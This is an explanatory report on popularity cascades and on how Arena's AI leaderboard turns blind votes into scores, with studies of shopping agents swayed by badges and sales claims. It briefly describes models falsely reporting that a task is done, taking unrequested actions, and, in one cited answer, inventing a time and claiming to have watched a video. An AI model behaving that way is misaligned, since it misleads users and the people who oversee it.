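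People also rely on the crowd less than the theory of cascades predicts. In another of the six experiments, groups of 20 or 40 people guessed in turn which of two urns a ball had come from. Each person saw one ball privately and all the earlier guesses. Once several people had agreed, the rational choice was to copy them, but enough participants trusted their own ball that wrong majorities tended to shrink. In van de Rijt's own experiment, which followed seven choices over longer sequences of people, the better option eventually won in all seven.

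*The marginal majority effect* (2024) states the condition more exactly, in terms of the pull of a bare majority. If that pull is stronger than the difference in quality between two options, the crowd can lock in on the worse one. Otherwise, it corrects itself. Suppose 45% of people would choose the worse of two advisors on their own judgement. If a small majority for that advisor persuades another ten people in every hundred, the advisor's share rises to 55% and the majority survives. If it persuades only three, the share is 48% and the majority disappears.

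Correction therefore depends on people noticing which option is better. People can judge a song by listening to it, but they often cannot tell good legal or financial advice from bad even after following it, so an inferior advisor is more likely to keep its lead. The experiments also gave people easy access to the unpopular options. An advisor that the press ignores, or that a platform puts on the fifth page of results, may never get the chance to win people over.

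### Copying to protect a reputation

In 1990, the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described a different reason for copying. In their model, as Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise it, a manager may imitate an earlier manager's decision in order to appear more able.

This works because skilled people tend to see the same evidence. Suppose that half of all fund managers are skilled, and that the skilled ones all see the same evidence about an investment, which is right 70% of the time. The unskilled ones are in effect guessing, although they do not know it. Two managers decide whether to invest, and an observer assumes that each followed their own evidence. After seeing how the investment turned out, the observer would judge the second manager as follows:

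| Second manager's decision | First manager's decision | Chance that the second manager is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 53% |
| Right | Wrong | 47% |
| Wrong | Right | 20% |

Two managers who make the same mistake look slightly more skilled than average, because both may have seen the same misleading evidence as every skilled manager, while a manager who is wrong alone looks unskilled. In this example, the second manager looks better by agreeing with the first whatever the outcome, and even being right alone is worse for a reputation than sharing a mistake. John Maynard Keynes made much the same observation about investors in 1936. An observer who suspected copying would give less credit for agreement, but Scharfstein and Stein found that managers can still copy when observers allow for it.

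In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguished informational cascades from *reputational cascades*, in which people protect their standing by going along with a view, whatever they believe. An analyst who privately doubts a popular stock may still recommend it, because colleagues would mock a "sell" rating if the price kept rising. The two processes can reinforce each other. Others may take the recommendation as sincere and count it as evidence, and the larger crowd then makes dissent even riskier.

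### Telling the two motives apart

A follower count does not show why people followed. The best way to separate their motives is to change who can see each person's choice. Music Lab participants could not share opinions with each other, and participants in the urn experiment answered through networked computers. Concern for reputation had little chance to affect either group, so their copying must have come mainly from information or from what caught their attention.

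Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s put people under more social pressure. Each subject had to say which of three lines matched another line, and the right answer was obvious. Five to eight people working for Asch answered first, all giving the same wrong answer. Subjects then gave that answer 37% of the time. When just one of Asch's people gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9%.

If subjects had been treating the earlier answers as evidence, one dissenter should have made only a modest difference, because about seven in eight of those answers were still wrong. The large fall in conformity suggests that many had been afraid to stand alone, though a dissenter may also have made subjects trust their own eyes more. Asch's result is also towards the high end of 133 similar studies, according to a review that van de Rijt cites.

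People who copied others for information should leave an advisor quickly after a credible bad result, while those who copied to protect their reputations have reason to wait until others leave. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly contrast cascades with conformity enforced by punishing deviants, which becomes harder to break the longer it lasts.

Concern for reputation also depends on whom the choice is for. An employee who chose a bad supplier has to explain the decision to a manager, and a popular choice is easier to defend. A bettor who loses money on a bad tipster gains little from knowing that others lost too. The studies of stock influencers in the previous section measured neither motive, so they cannot show how much of those followings came from copying, or why people copied.

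### Arena's place in the AI market

The best-known popularity ranking of AI models comes from Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The user can also call a tie or reject both answers, and those votes count too. Users can also chat with named models, but Arena leaves votes from those chats out of its rankings.

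This design blocks both kinds of copying at the moment of the vote. As long as the answers do not reveal which models wrote them, voters cannot favour a famous company or follow the current leader, and nobody will think less of them for an unusual choice. Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. This gives them more votes, and so more precise scores, but does not in itself raise the share of comparisons they win.

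The published ranking has no such protection. Journalists, investors and buyers see the names in order, much like the Music Lab participants who saw songs sorted by downloads, so the decisions they base on the votes may not be independent even if the votes are.

Arena has also become a large business. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started it in 2023, and it raised $100 million as a company in May 2025. That September it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, which uses the community's feedback to analyse models for developers and other companies. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, when its annualised revenue was about $30 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). The company said then that users had cast 50 million votes since May 2025.

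Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Preqin, a financial data company, lists Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors.

Much of this money comes from companies whose models Arena ranks. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares Arena to Nielsen, the firm that measures television audiences, because Arena collects users' preferences and sells them to AI developers. Arena therefore has a reason to keep developers happy, which is a conflict of interest. This isn't evidence that Arena has changed any model's rank, and the company says it treats all models the same.

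Arena described itself as a neutral third party when it announced the October round. It also added an alignment ranking, based on whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that a task is complete. OpenAI's models did well in the preliminary results, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth.

#### What its influence amounts to

AI developers pay for Arena's data, test unreleased models on its platform and cite its ranks in publicity. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit", and Google's announcement of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 mentioned the model's first place on the leaderboard. The press also reports the ranks. SiliconANGLE listed the top three models in its report on the January funding round. LMArena says that votes have changed how developers train models and which ones they release, though it has a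 commercial interest in saying so.

It is less clear that buyers or investors choose AI models because of their rank. A highly ranked model may sell well because it is good, because its developer is famous or because it comes with software that a company already uses. Arena's funding does not settle the question, since its investors were backing it because they expected demand for evaluations. To show a cascade, researchers would need evidence that buyers followed the ranking even when their own trials favored a different model. They could also compare models with almost identical scores and check whether the one ranked first gained more customers than the one ranked second.

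Buyers of AI models may have both motives. A small business without the time to test ten models may reasonably treat a high rank as evidence of quality. A manager at a large company may choose the top model because that choice will be easier to defend if the project fails. However, IT之家 reports that companies are no longer satisfied with standard test scores and want to know which model suits their own work. Buyers who run their own tests make a cascade less likely, especially if they publish the results.

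### AI agents that follow the crowd

AI systems can also copy other people's choices. For example, a shopping agent, which is an AI model that chooses products for a user, may see star ratings, review counts and "best seller" badges as it chooses.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to measure how much these signals matter. Each page showed eight products in a category such as toothpaste or office lamps, and the agent had to buy one for a typical customer. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, so differences in the agents' choices show the effect of each one. The table shows how often an agent would buy a product that it would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for reviews are calculated from the researchers' estimates.

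| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Number of reviews doubled | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" label added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The "Overall Pick" badge is an endorsement by the shop, while the number of reviews is closer to a count of earlier buyers. All three agents responded to both. A seller who gained the badge could raise the price by 65% to 138%, depending on the agent, without losing sales.

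Following these signals can be reasonable, since in a real shop a product with many good reviews may well be better than one with few. But the badges in the experiment were random, so they contained no information about quality, and the agents had no way to know that.

People seem to respond less strongly to ratings than AI models do. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 AI models and 30 people choices between the same pairs of products. A higher rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, a difference that could have been due to chance. For most of the models, the effect was between 30 and 80 points. When two products had the same price and rating, a line such as "This product is a best seller!" also influenced the models' choices. The human sample was small, but the gap between people and most models is large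 enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain all of it.

Agents do not treat all claims of popularity alike. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two equivalent products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The results for headphones show how much extra the models would in effect pay for each claim:

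| Claim in the description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |

Vague or modest claims had almost no effect, but the strongest one affected GPT-4o's choices as much as a price difference of more than a fifth. The stronger claims also used more emphatic wording, so the number of customers may not explain the whole increase. The test covered only six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, and newer models may behave differently.

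Some agents choose other software much as people choose advisors. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models chose tools, such as weather services, from descriptions written by the tools' providers, and gave checkable claims no more weight than plain praise. The models in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) differed widely in how much weight they gave ratings, review counts and price when choosing between Amazon sellers.

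AI agents can copy each other as well. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes research in which agents changed their choices when they were unsure and their peers seemed confident. This resembles an informational cascade, and the copying could spread quickly if agents' purchases add to the counts that other agents see. The shopping experiments do not test that, because the researchers set the ratings and badges, and the agents' choices never changed them. Thousands of purchases by agents that run on the same model would also be weaker evidence than thousands of independent ones, since the agents share biases.

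Users can reduce the effect by saying what they want. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the added sales lines had almost no influence. Agents told that the user valued such recommendations highly followed those lines almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to prioritise price made the "Overall Pick" badge less persuasive, but telling them to ignore a product's position on the page did little to stop them favouring products at the top.

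## How votes become an AI ranking

Arena builds its rankings from blind votes between two answers. Suppose a user asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit because the carpet is worn. The user reads both answers, can continue the conversation, and then picks the better answer, calls a tie or rejects the pair by voting "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). Arena then reveals the models' names.

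Each vote records which answer the user preferred, but not why or by how much. Arena combines millions of these votes to give each model a score. On November 22, 2026, its main text ranking listed 427 models and a total of 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

### From votes to scores

At first, Arena updated its scores after every vote using the Elo system from chess. The winner took points from the loser, and more of them if the result was a surprise. Elo gives recent votes more weight than old ones, so the same votes in a different order produce different scores. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of an AI model doesn't change. In December 2023, LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena, switched to the Bradley–Terry model. According to its *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the change made scores much more stable and margins of error more precise.

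The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one score. The difference between two scores predicts how often one competitor beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

The 400 sets the scale, so a model that leads by 400 points has odds of 10 to 1 and should win 91% of the time. The expected win rate is 76% for a lead of 200 points, 64% for 100 points, 57% for 50 points and 52% for 15 points. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every score would not change any prediction.

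Here is a small example, in which users compare each pair of three models 100 times and never call a tie:

| Pair | Actual result | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60 | A wins 58.5 |
| B against C | B wins 60 | B wins 58.5 |
| A against C | A wins 65 | A wins 66.5 |

With the average set at 1,500, the best-fitting scores are about 1,560 for A, 1,500 for B and 1,440 for C. No set of scores matches all three results exactly. A beat B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beat C at the same odds. Scores that matched both results would imply that A beats C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, but A actually won 65% of the time. The best-fitting scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, which is 125 for A, 100 for B and 75 for C.

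Arena does the same for hundreds of models at once, counting a tie as half a win for each side. One more vote changes a model's score very little. A win over an equally strong opponent adds about 0.08 points if the model has 4,000 votes, and about 0.004 points if it has 84,000.

### What the gaps on the leaderboard mean

The table shows the top ten for November 23–29, 2026, from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings. The last column applies the formula to the scores.

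| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Expected win rate against tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 | 53.7% |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 52.7% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 51.6% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 51.6% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 50.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 50.4% |
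| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 50.3% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 ± 8 | 5,842 | 50.1% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 ± 5 | 22,920 | 50.1% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,030 | – |

If users compared the first and tenth models 100 times, they would prefer the first about 54 times on average. The top ten were closer in early September. IT之家 reported scores from 1,507 to 1,492, a gap of 15 points, so the leader would have beaten the tenth model about 52 times in 100.

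When scores are this close, a model can lose several places without getting noticeably worse. Claude Fable 5 was first in early September with 1,507 points. By late November, newer models had pushed it down to sixth, although its score had fallen by only three points. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 swapped seventh and eighth place in the last week of November after a one-point change.

Arena also publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which is the range of ranks it could have once every model's margin of error is taken into account. In a table from about mid-November, the leader's spread was first to third, and the ninth-place model's was fourth to twentieth.

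The rank spread is cautious because it counts two models as tied whenever their ranges overlap. In the table above, Gemini 4 Carbon's range of 1,517 to 1,537 slightly overlaps Muse Wonder's range of 1,506 to 1,518. But the gap between their scores is 15 points, and its margin of error is only about 12 if the two errors are independent, so Gemini 4 Carbon is probably ahead. Its seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon could easily be luck.

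Ties affect the gaps too, because counting a tie as half a win pulls both models towards an even result. The gap between first and tenth in Arena's mid-November table is 29 points, but 36 in a version that leaves ties out.

Gaps are wider on some tasks. In Arena's web development ranking in late November, the first-place model led the tenth by 77 points, which means a win rate of 61% against it. The order also differed from the general text ranking. Anthropic's models took the first three places, Gemini 4 Carbon was fourth, and OpenAI had four models in the top ten, compared with none for general text. Someone who wants a model to build websites would learn little from the general ranking.

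### How two votes changed the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In an older Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing just two moved first place from one preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to another.

To find those votes, the researchers estimated how much each one affected the gap between the two models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the whole ranking to confirm the change. In both removed votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to make Python code that others could install, and the other had wanted ideas for C++ projects for a student's CV.

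Upsets like these have a large effect on scores. A model drops nearly twice as many points when it loses to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time as when it loses to an equal. GPT-5.1 later compared both pairs of answers and chose GPT-4's each time. The voters may have had unusual tastes, or they may have misclicked or not been paying attention, as Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

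The result shows that the top two models were almost tied, so their order was little help in choosing between them. It does not show that two votes could rearrange the whole leaderboard. In every Arena ranking change that Huang and colleagues inspected, the removed votes involved at least one of the models that changed places. They had to remove 38 votes to change the leader after excluding the second-placed model, and 63 after excluding the second to fifth models. When ranks were based on margins of error, they had to remove 29 votes to change the set of models tied for first.

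The researchers also chose the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random, or about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1% at random, it stayed first in 97.

The percentage of votes removed, 0.003%, makes the ranking seem more fragile than it is, because most votes didn't involve the top two models. The same is true today. By a rough calculation, removing about 90 of Gemini 4 Carbon's wins over similarly strong models would erase its seven-point lead. Those wins are about 2% of its own votes but only 0.001% of all votes.

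Close competitors cause the same problem in sport. Huang and colleagues could change the top team in a historical basketball ranking by removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games. The most stable AI ranking they tested was MT-bench, where they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. MT-bench used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, mostly graduate students, which may have made the votes more consistent. It also compared only six models, so a near-tie for first place was less likely.

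### What the scores assume

Arena can rank two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as other comparisons connect them. In the three-model example, A's and C's results against B alone would put A about 141 points ahead of C. If no chain of comparisons linked two models, the votes could not show which was better. A model that won every vote would also be a problem, because no score would be high enough to fit its results.

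Arena's scores rely heavily on these chains. The log that Chen and colleagues studied includes 106 models with fixed versions, which could form 5,565 pairs, but only 2,231 of those pairs were compared directly.

The scores also depend on which comparisons take place. Arena shows some models more often than others, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not invalidate the fit if the choice of models to show depends only on earlier votes. If a developer tests several versions privately and publishes the best, however, that version may have scored highest by luck.

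Arena's voters are volunteers who ask whatever they like, so they may not represent the people who later rely on the ranking. Some also vote far more than others. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, so the votes are not fully independent.

This can make the published margins of error too narrow. In Arena data from 2023 and 2024, Bakshi and colleagues found about 1.7 times as much variation in results as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for independent votes. Allowing for this extra variation would widen the margins by about 30%, but by only about 6% in a smaller dataset from 2025.

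#### One score for each model

A single score per model cannot represent circular preferences, where users prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These might arise if each model is good at something different. Bakshi and colleagues tested a more flexible statistical model that allows circular preferences, and it predicted new votes hardly any better than Bradley–Terry did. Such preferences therefore do not seem to be a serious problem for Arena.

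They did find a problem with closely related models. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu gave the example of two recordings of the same piece. A listener choosing between them notices the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. Two versions of an AI model also write mostly alike, so the remaining differences decide the vote.

Bakshi and colleagues measured this by adding a multiplier, k, to the Bradley–Terry model:

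log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B)

Here the scores are on the natural logarithmic scale, and k is 1 for unrelated models. In the 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. The larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that were not ties, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

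Votes between versions of the same model also ended in a tie more often, 44% of the time compared with 35% for unrelated models. The multipliers above exclude ties. Counting ties as half wins, as Arena does, lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, so the effect on Arena's own scores is smaller. The 2025 data suggested an effect in the same direction but were too limited to measure it precisely.

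Correcting for family relationships hardly changed the ranking in the older data. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and by eight at most, no model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped positions. One reason is that about 89% of the votes were on pairs of unrelated models.

A different correction, based on how similar the answers were, moved some scores in the 2025 data by up to 21 points. Scores changed most for models whose answers were unlike those of other models. Only 26 points now separate first place from tenth, so a 21-point change could reorder the top of the leaderboard.

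A company deciding whether to replace a model with a new version should look at votes that compare the two directly. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate with a typical error of three percentage points. Comparing the two versions only through other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes there were.

### When voters raise their standards

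Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse. Sometimes its developer has changed it, but the users may also have come to expect more. Chen and colleagues separated these explanations by studying 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, between models that did not change. The models were either dated versions that developers promise not to alter or open models with fixed weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

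Voters became steadily harsher. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. These extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while the share of ordinary ties stayed the same. When voters did choose an answer, they picked the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time throughout, and that share changed by 0.00 points a month.

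The relative results were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and then levelled off around December. The figure also pools many pairs of models, so the gap could have narrowed in some pairs and widened in others.

#### Checking other explanations

Chen and colleagues tested whether harder questions could explain the rise. After adjusting for language, topic and several measures of difficulty, they still found a rise of 1.63 points a month. For easy questions in English, it was 1.30 points a month. Changes to Arena's website did not explain the rise either, since the share kept rising between changes.

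Developers can also change how they run a fixed model, for example by limiting the length of its answers. The rise was smaller, at 1.16 points a month, for models whose answers stayed about the same length.

People who voted over a period of at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so sceptics replacing enthusiasts cannot fully explain the trend. Newcomers were also harsher, from their first recorded vote, than earlier newcomers had been. They may have expected more after using better AI systems elsewhere.

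Seeing one excellent answer did not make people harsher in their next vote, so the change seems to come from longer experience. The models on Arena improved so much that one drawn from August 2024 would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet across all votes, including those on newer models, users chose "both are bad" about as often as before, at 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

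The evidence for rising standards is strong but indirect. The data contain no questions or answers, so some increase in question difficulty may have gone unmeasured. Chen and colleagues identify voters by network address, which several people can share, and cannot tell whether users wanted better answers or had become better at noticing mistakes.

#### Why comparisons hold up better than ratings

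Chen and colleagues explain the votes with a simple model. Each voter has a minimum standard and rejects both answers if neither meets it. Otherwise, the voter chooses the better one.

Suppose answer A deserves 7 out of 10 and answer B deserves 6. A voter with a standard of 5 chooses A. If the standard rises to 6.5, the voter still chooses A, and if it rises to 8, the voter rejects both. B never wins, because the voter judges both answers by the same standard at the same time.

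Separate ratings lack this protection. Suppose users rate each answer by how far it exceeds their standard. In January, when the standard is 5, an answer worth 7 gets a rating of +2. By August the standard has risen to 6.5, and a better answer, worth 7.5, gets only +1. Someone who compared the two ratings would wrongly conclude that the older model was better.

Rising standards can still affect Arena's scores, though, because its published method from that period counted "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose 70% of the votes between two models pick a winner, the rest count as ties, and the stronger model wins 66.5% of the votes that pick a winner. If the share of votes that pick a winner falls to 56% and the stronger model still wins 66.5% of them, its lead shrinks from about 82 points to 65, even though neither model has changed.

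Users also need to know whether the better answer was good enough, which comparisons don't show. The "both are bad" votes help, but their meaning changes over time. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models on the platform as a reference. If users reject those models more often, the platform can estimate how far standards have risen and adjust the results for other models. When the researchers tried this on 18 models, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. They recommend publishing the unadjusted figures too, because users' needs may really have grown.

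## What voters reward in an answer

A high arena score means voters often preferred a model's answers. It is evidence of reliability only if voters can recognise reliable answers and choose them. People rated products and doctors online long before they voted on AI answers, and researchers have compared those ratings with independent measures of quality.

### Ratings of products and doctors

In *Navigating by the stars* (2016), de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein compared Amazon user ratings with scores from Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products. They covered 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms. When two products were compared, the one with the higher user rating did better in the tests 57% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings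 misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). The ratings did not predict resale values either, although reliable products tend to hold their value.

These ratings were averages, which should cancel out many individual mistakes if buyers judge independently. But some products had too few ratings for this to work, and buyers shared biases. When two products did equally well in the tests, buyers tended to give more stars to the more expensive one or the one from a premium brand.

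Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, replied that the weak match was unsurprising, partly because buyers differ and use ratings in different ways. They also questioned whether it mattered, and for some products it may not. Someone who rates a bike helmet for comfort helps other people who want a comfortable helmet. But few smoke alarm owners ever find out how well their alarm detects a fire, so their ratings mostly reflect other things.

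Daskivich, Houman and colleagues (2017), in *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance*, compared patients' ratings of 78 specialists on five websites with measures such as how many patients returned to hospital within 30 days. They found no significant association, and the ratings did not match other doctors' opinions either. Depending on the website, between 5% and 32% of the specialists in the lowest quarter for performance were also in the lowest quarter for ratings, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

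However, in five of ten comparisons between websites, a doctor's rating on one site predicted the rating on the other, so the ratings were not random. Patients seem to agree about something other than clinical performance.

A sample of 78 doctors could miss a modest link. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues, 2016) covered 614 heart surgeons in the five US states that publish surgeons' death rates after bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The quarter of surgeons with the lowest death rates (0.41% or less) and the quarter with the highest (2.34% or more) both had an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. The correlation between ratings and death rates was −0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

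Both figures are noisy. The median surgeon had only four reviews. A surgeon who performs 100 bypass operations would expect one or two deaths, so luck can change the death rate a lot. Patients may therefore perceive a little more than the correlation suggests, but someone choosing a surgeon would still learn almost nothing about survival from the star ratings. Okike and colleagues suggest they may reflect waiting times or bedside manner instead.

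### How much accuracy counts on Arena

Arena's voters are in a better position than patients, because they see two answers to their own question side by side. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated these voters' preferences from 128,317 votes. The votes come from summer 2024 and April to July 2025, and cover English-language conversations with 105 models.

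The researchers had an AI model, GLM 5.2, score each answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, ignoring style and helpfulness. One answer scored 10 for saying that the cube root of 27 is 3. Another scored 5 because it gave the right dates for China's college entrance exam in two recent years but the wrong rule for when the exam takes place. A third scored 0. The user had asked when a player came up to bat in a video, and the answering model made up a time and claimed to have watched the video.

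Fradkin and colleagues also measured 13 features of each answer's style, including its length and its use of lists, tables and emoji. They then extended the kind of statistical model that Arena uses for its rankings. Their version gives each answer a value based on its accuracy, its style and which AI model wrote it, and predicts the vote from the difference between the two answers' values.

Accuracy had the largest effect, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows how often an average user would choose a perfect answer over a less accurate one in the same style from the same model.

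| Score of the less accurate answer | How often the perfect answer wins |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 1 | 95% |

Voters prefer an answer that scores 7 to one that scores 3 in 73% of choices. They therefore heavily penalize a badly wrong answer, but barely distinguish a perfect answer from one with a small mistake.

Length can outweigh small mistakes. If two answers are otherwise equal, one that is a standard deviation longer, or very roughly three times as long, wins 60% of the time. On these estimates, a long answer with an accuracy score of 6 would do about as well as a perfect answer of ordinary length. This preference may be reasonable, because a longer answer may cover something the user needed that the accuracy score doesn't measure.

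About 56% of the answers in the sample scored 9 or 10 for accuracy, and only 15% scored 3 or lower. Accuracy counts least near the top of the scale. When two answers had different scores, the more accurate one won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. When the scores fell in different bands (0–3, 4–6 or 7–10), it won 64% of the time.

Accuracy also counted less on questions where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. On those questions, a perfect answer's win rate against one that scored 7 fell from 57% to about 54%.

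#### How voters differ

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. That figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data equally well.

A version with three types of user fitted the data better than either. In it, 35% of users put almost no weight on accuracy, 48% put about a fifth of the average weight on it, and 17% put more than five times the average. If that is right, the last group accounts for about nine-tenths of the total weight on accuracy.

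These may not be fixed types of people. Arena seldom links one person's votes together, and the study treats each vote as separate. The same user might carefully check an answer to a tax question and then judge a poem by its style.

Tastes in style vary even more. Adding a table raises an answer's chance of winning to 54% for the average user, but 42% of users prefer the answer without one. Similarly, 46% dislike emoji, though only 9% prefer shorter answers. In a simulation with ten models, the model that best suited the average user was not the best one for 53% of users. A single ranking would therefore point most users to the wrong model for their tastes, even if every vote were sincere.

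#### The limits of an AI judge

The study's conclusions about accuracy depend on GLM 5.2's scores. To check those scores, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score a sample of the same answers. The two models put an answer in the same band 81% of the time. Their kappa was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The two models disagreed most about partly accurate answers. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 91% of the high-scoring answers in the top band, but it kept only 46% of the middling ones in the middle band, moving 37% up and 17% down. The models also disagreed more often about long questions and answers. Because both judges are AI models, they may make some of the same mistakes.

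Random errors in the scores would make voters look less concerned with accuracy than they are. If many answers scored 7 were really perfect, voters would be right to treat them like answers scored 10. The effect at the top of the scale may therefore look small partly because of the judge's errors. For creative requests with nothing to verify, GLM 5.2's "accuracy" score instead measured consistency and whether the answer followed instructions.

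The large effect at the bottom is harder to dismiss, because noisy scores would tend to hide a preference for accuracy and the study still found a strong one.

### Bold text, length and vocabulary

The French government runs its own arena, Compar:IA, where users compare two unnamed models much as they do on Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 French-language votes in which the user picked a winner. They measured only the text visible when the user voted. Zilinskas is affiliated with Compar:IA.

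Their method, *style control*, adjusts a ranking for the way models present their answers. Arena's researchers developed it in 2024. It adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + (weight of each style feature × difference in that feature)

Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of about 70 points, but A typically uses one standard deviation more bold text. If that difference raises the odds of winning by 19%, it accounts for about 30 of the 70 points. The adjusted lead is 40 points, or a win rate of 56%.

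The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when a feature was one standard deviation greater, after controlling for which model wrote the answer.

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
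| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The estimates mostly shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. Long answers usually have more headings, lists and bold text, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each feature matters on its own. Bold text and varied vocabulary remained the most clearly associated with voters' preferences.

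Varied vocabulary here means the share of different words in each run of 50 words. A run with 40 different words scores 0.8. This measure barely depends on total length, but it could reflect technical or specific language as well as good writing.

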